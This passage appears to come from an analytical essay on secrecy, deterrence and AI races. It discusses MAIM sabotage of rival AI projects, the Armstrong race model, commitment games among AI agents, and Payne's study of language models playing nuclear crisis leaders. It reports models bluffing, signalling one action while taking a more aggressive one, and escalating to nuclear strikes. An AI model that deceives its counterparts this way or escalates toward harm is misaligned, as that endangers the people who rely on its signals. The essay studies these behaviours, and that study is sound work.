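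The day before the statement appeared, the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. She concluded that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies cited her article in support of their own testing. She called responsible disclosure essential and did not object to keeping dangerous findings confidential for a time.

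Her argument resembles Ambros's warning that the Allies would soon copy tabun, except that rivals would not need to capture a shell first. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her. This is weaker evidence about China or smaller laboratories, since OpenAI and Anthropic have similar models and computing power. But if she is right, a government that relies on being the only one with such a secret may be wrong within months. It could then make the Allies' mistake of assuming that its rivals lack a capability because it has not seen evidence of it.

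### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal for AI deterrence between states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state came close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore try to disable the project. They could spy on it, secretly tamper with the model's training, launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, fire missiles. A state that expected this would not try for dominance.

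Hendrycks and his co-authors think that AI superpowers are already in this position. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. Their argument about what states would do relies on precedents such as Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment.

The German case suggests a difficulty for MAIM, which depends on beliefs about two different capabilities. A state that overestimates its rivals' ability to sabotage its project will be more cautious, as Germany may have been out of fear of Allied nerve agents. But a state that overestimates how close a rival is to superintelligence has more reason to attack.

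Let q be the chance, as a state sees it, that a rival's project will lead to disaster for it, L the loss if that happens, and K the cost of sabotaging the project, including any retaliation. If sabotage is sure to work, it pays when

q > K / L

With invented values of 10 for K and 100 for L, a 10 per cent chance is enough to justify an attack. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The larger the imagined danger, the less evidence a state needs before it attacks. In the German example, a more terrible imagined weapon also reduced the evidence needed, but that evidence led Germany to hold back.

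Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk, and that rumours alone could cause alarm. A state with several rivals could therefore lose its project because just one of them overestimates the risk.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme among the historical precedents for this kind of regime. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain damaged the heavy-water plant at Vemork in 1943 because the Allies feared a German atomic bomb, but Allied investigators later found that Germany had been nowhere near building one. The precedent is less reassuring than it looks because overestimating the enemy led the Allies to attack, whereas a similar mistake about Allied chemical weapons may have kept Germany from using gas.

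*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a regime in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Large data centres are easy to photograph from space, but photographs don't show what the computers inside are doing. The companies' surprise at their progress on encryption suggests that important advances can come from a model without any new construction.

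*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that spying on AI companies is easy, since an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office messaging service Slack would be enough to get into most of them. This is plausible for companies with ordinary security, but the regime's stability then depends on those companies staying careless. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models, which makes theft harder but also leaves other governments less informed.

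*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes this objection further, arguing that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a state could threaten them only with missiles, and the result would be dangerously unstable.

Secrecy also conflicts with credibility. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But a state that demonstrates a way into a rival's computers shows the rival what to fix, so the least damaging tools are also the hardest to use as threats. A government that claimed to have such tools without offering proof would be relying on strategic ambiguity.

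Covert sabotage is an even worse signal. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which gives a saboteur cover. If the victim blames bad luck, it will try again, and if it mistakes a chance failure for sabotage, it may retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends inspections. An AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project kept to agreed limits, without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this speculative but increasingly plausible. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of weapons inspections, proof of weakness could invite an attack. That danger is smaller for AI projects because rivals want to sabotage those that are too strong. Proof that a project is ordinary would therefore protect it, unless rivals also meant to exploit the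 state's weakness.

### Races in which knowledge can raise the risk

Openness may be less helpful when the danger comes from haste. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams, which could be companies or states, racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking more risk.

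An unsafe AI is a disaster worth 0 to everyone, while a safe one is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe AI no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. When two teams know both capabilities, the leader can afford to be only as careful as its lead allows:

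leader's safety = lead / e (up to a maximum of 1)

The leading team limits its caution because, if it were more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. With complete enmity, the winner's AI is safe only 10 per cent of the time when the lead is 0.1, and 60 per cent of the time when the lead is 0.6. Information is therefore most dangerous when it shows the race is close.

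The average effect is more complicated. Suppose there are two teams, and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model's equations then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Complete enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

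In this example the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capabilities. Once they know these, learning the rival's capability makes no difference to the danger on average if enmity is complete, and makes the race safer if it is not. Real developers know at least roughly how capable they are, so the last two rows are the relevant ones. But if the range of capabilities is twice as wide and enmity is a half, learning the rival's capability raises the chance of disaster from about 19 to 23 per cent.

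*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also finds that more information about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous. These results are about simplified teams, and nobody has measured enmity between AI companies. They are still a good reason to doubt any general rule that rivals should share more information or that they should share less.

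Doubt restrains the teams in these models for a different reason than it may have restrained Germany. A German leader who was unsure about Allied nerve agents had to fear retaliation. A team that is unsure how close the race is faces no retaliation, but it cannot tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only make its own AI more dangerous. Exaggerating a competitor's strength could therefore make a company more reckless, because under the formula a team is less careful when it believes a rival has nearly caught up.

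### How AI agents might prove things about themselves

AI agents might be able to share some private information more easily than governments can. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues include information asymmetries among seven risk factors in systems with many AI agents. They argue, much as Fearon did about states, that private information could lead two such agents into conflict even when both would prefer a settlement.

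Software can be inspected in ways that a general's mind cannot. An agent could let a rival read its code, let a program that both sides trust examine it and report a single fact about it, or take a test under the rival's supervision. But reading a modern AI model's internal numbers does not reliably show what it will do, and the rival would also need to know that the model it inspected was the one in use.

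A simpler way to prove something later is to publish a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into the text. In November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, who had been told about Anthropic's unpublished result, posted a hash of the paper's title so he could later show he had known it. Aaronson says Michael DeBono then recovered the title with help from two AI models, basically by guessing every plausible title. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string before computing the hash. An agent whose secret has only a few possible values, such as whether it has a certain weapon, would need the same precaution.

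Even a fact that is easy to prove can be dangerous to disclose, as Japan's war plans were in 1904. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton address this problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022). The agents in their model can promise to reveal information on condition that the other side makes a suitable promise in return, and can make their later actions depend on what both have revealed.

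Suppose two agents dispute $100, fighting would cost each $20, and one has secret evidence that it would win 70 per cent of the time. It will not show the evidence to a rival that could use it to prepare a better defence. But the stronger agent could offer to reveal the evidence if the rival first binds itself to divide the money according to the proven odds. The stronger agent would then get $70 instead of the $50 it would average by fighting, and the weaker one would get $30 instead of $10.

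DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under demanding conditions, agents with these abilities can reach an outcome that no alternative would improve for both, even given all the facts. The agents must be able to prove their private information, bind themselves to conditional promises, and recognise a binding promise by the other side. Each must also do at least as well by cooperating as by refusing and being punished by the other side. The theorem shows only that such an outcome is possible, so the agents could still settle on a worse one.

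Britain and Germany met none of these conditions in 1943, and the Allies would not have wanted a bargain anyway if Germany's mistaken belief that they had nerve agents was protecting them. If AI agents did meet these conditions, silence about their capabilities would suggest weakness, and it would be much harder for them to deter rivals by keeping them uncertain.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

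The most relevant experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had language models play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. It used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models have since replaced all three. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both models wrote an assessment of the situation and a prediction of the rival's next move. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, with tactical nuclear use starting at 450 and full nuclear war at 1,000, but showed the models only descriptions in words. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident.

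Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini's only half the time. Claude's bluffing was the most systematic. At low stakes its actions matched its signals in 84 per cent of cases, but at higher levels of conflict it usually acted more aggressively than it had signalled. On one turn it signalled nuclear posturing (175) and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike (850).

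In the games without a deadline, the models forecast their rivals' moves fairly well. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals' aggression and lost all four of its games against other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the median of its most aggressive actions rose from 175 to 900.

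Its rivals had trouble adjusting to this. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini noted that a rival that kept making empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted a threat rather than an attack.

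GPT-5.2 seems to have judged Claude partly by its own habits. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and did not consider that it might be deliberate. Payne calls this projection. It strongly resembles mirror-imaging and is probably the closest parallel in these experiments to the mistake German experts may have made about the Allied journals.

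Payne describes one of GPT-5.2's late nuclear attacks as the cunning use of a reputation for restraint. That interpretation is uncertain because Payne gives conflicting accounts of the last turn, on which GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign (725). In the main account, GPT-5.2 chose that same action, and a simulated accident then raised it to full nuclear war. But in a footnote, and in two others on GPT-5.2's deadline games, Payne writes that the model chose full nuclear war itself. If the main account is right, GPT-5.2 did what it had announced that turn, and much of the surprise came from the accident.

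Threats in these games more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in most games, and no model chose even a minimal concession. The models' most conciliatory step was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Payne also found that conflict accelerated when both sides regarded each other as highly credible. This casts some doubt on MAIM's assumption that states will back down from a project once they believe their rivals' threats.

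This supports only limited conclusions, because the models were playing a game with a winner, nobody could die, and there were only 21 games. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. But a 2024 study he cites, by Lamparth and colleagues, also found language models significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

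Payne's results on forecasting and bluffing mostly concern a rival's intentions, while Germany was mistaken about its enemies' weapons. A test closer to the German case would give models a secret weapon in some games, falsely lead their rivals to suspect one in others, and compare how often the rivals attacked. That would show whether suspecting a weapon that doesn't exist restrains language models or makes them attack sooner.

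Governments that use commercial models may also be less able to keep secrets than Hitler was. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in a simpler game about cooperation, Payne and a colleague found that models from different companies had recognisable styles. A state that knew which model was advising its rival could run thousands of practice crises against a copy. But someone who had studied GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have expected it to stay passive, and would have been badly wrong as a deadline approached.
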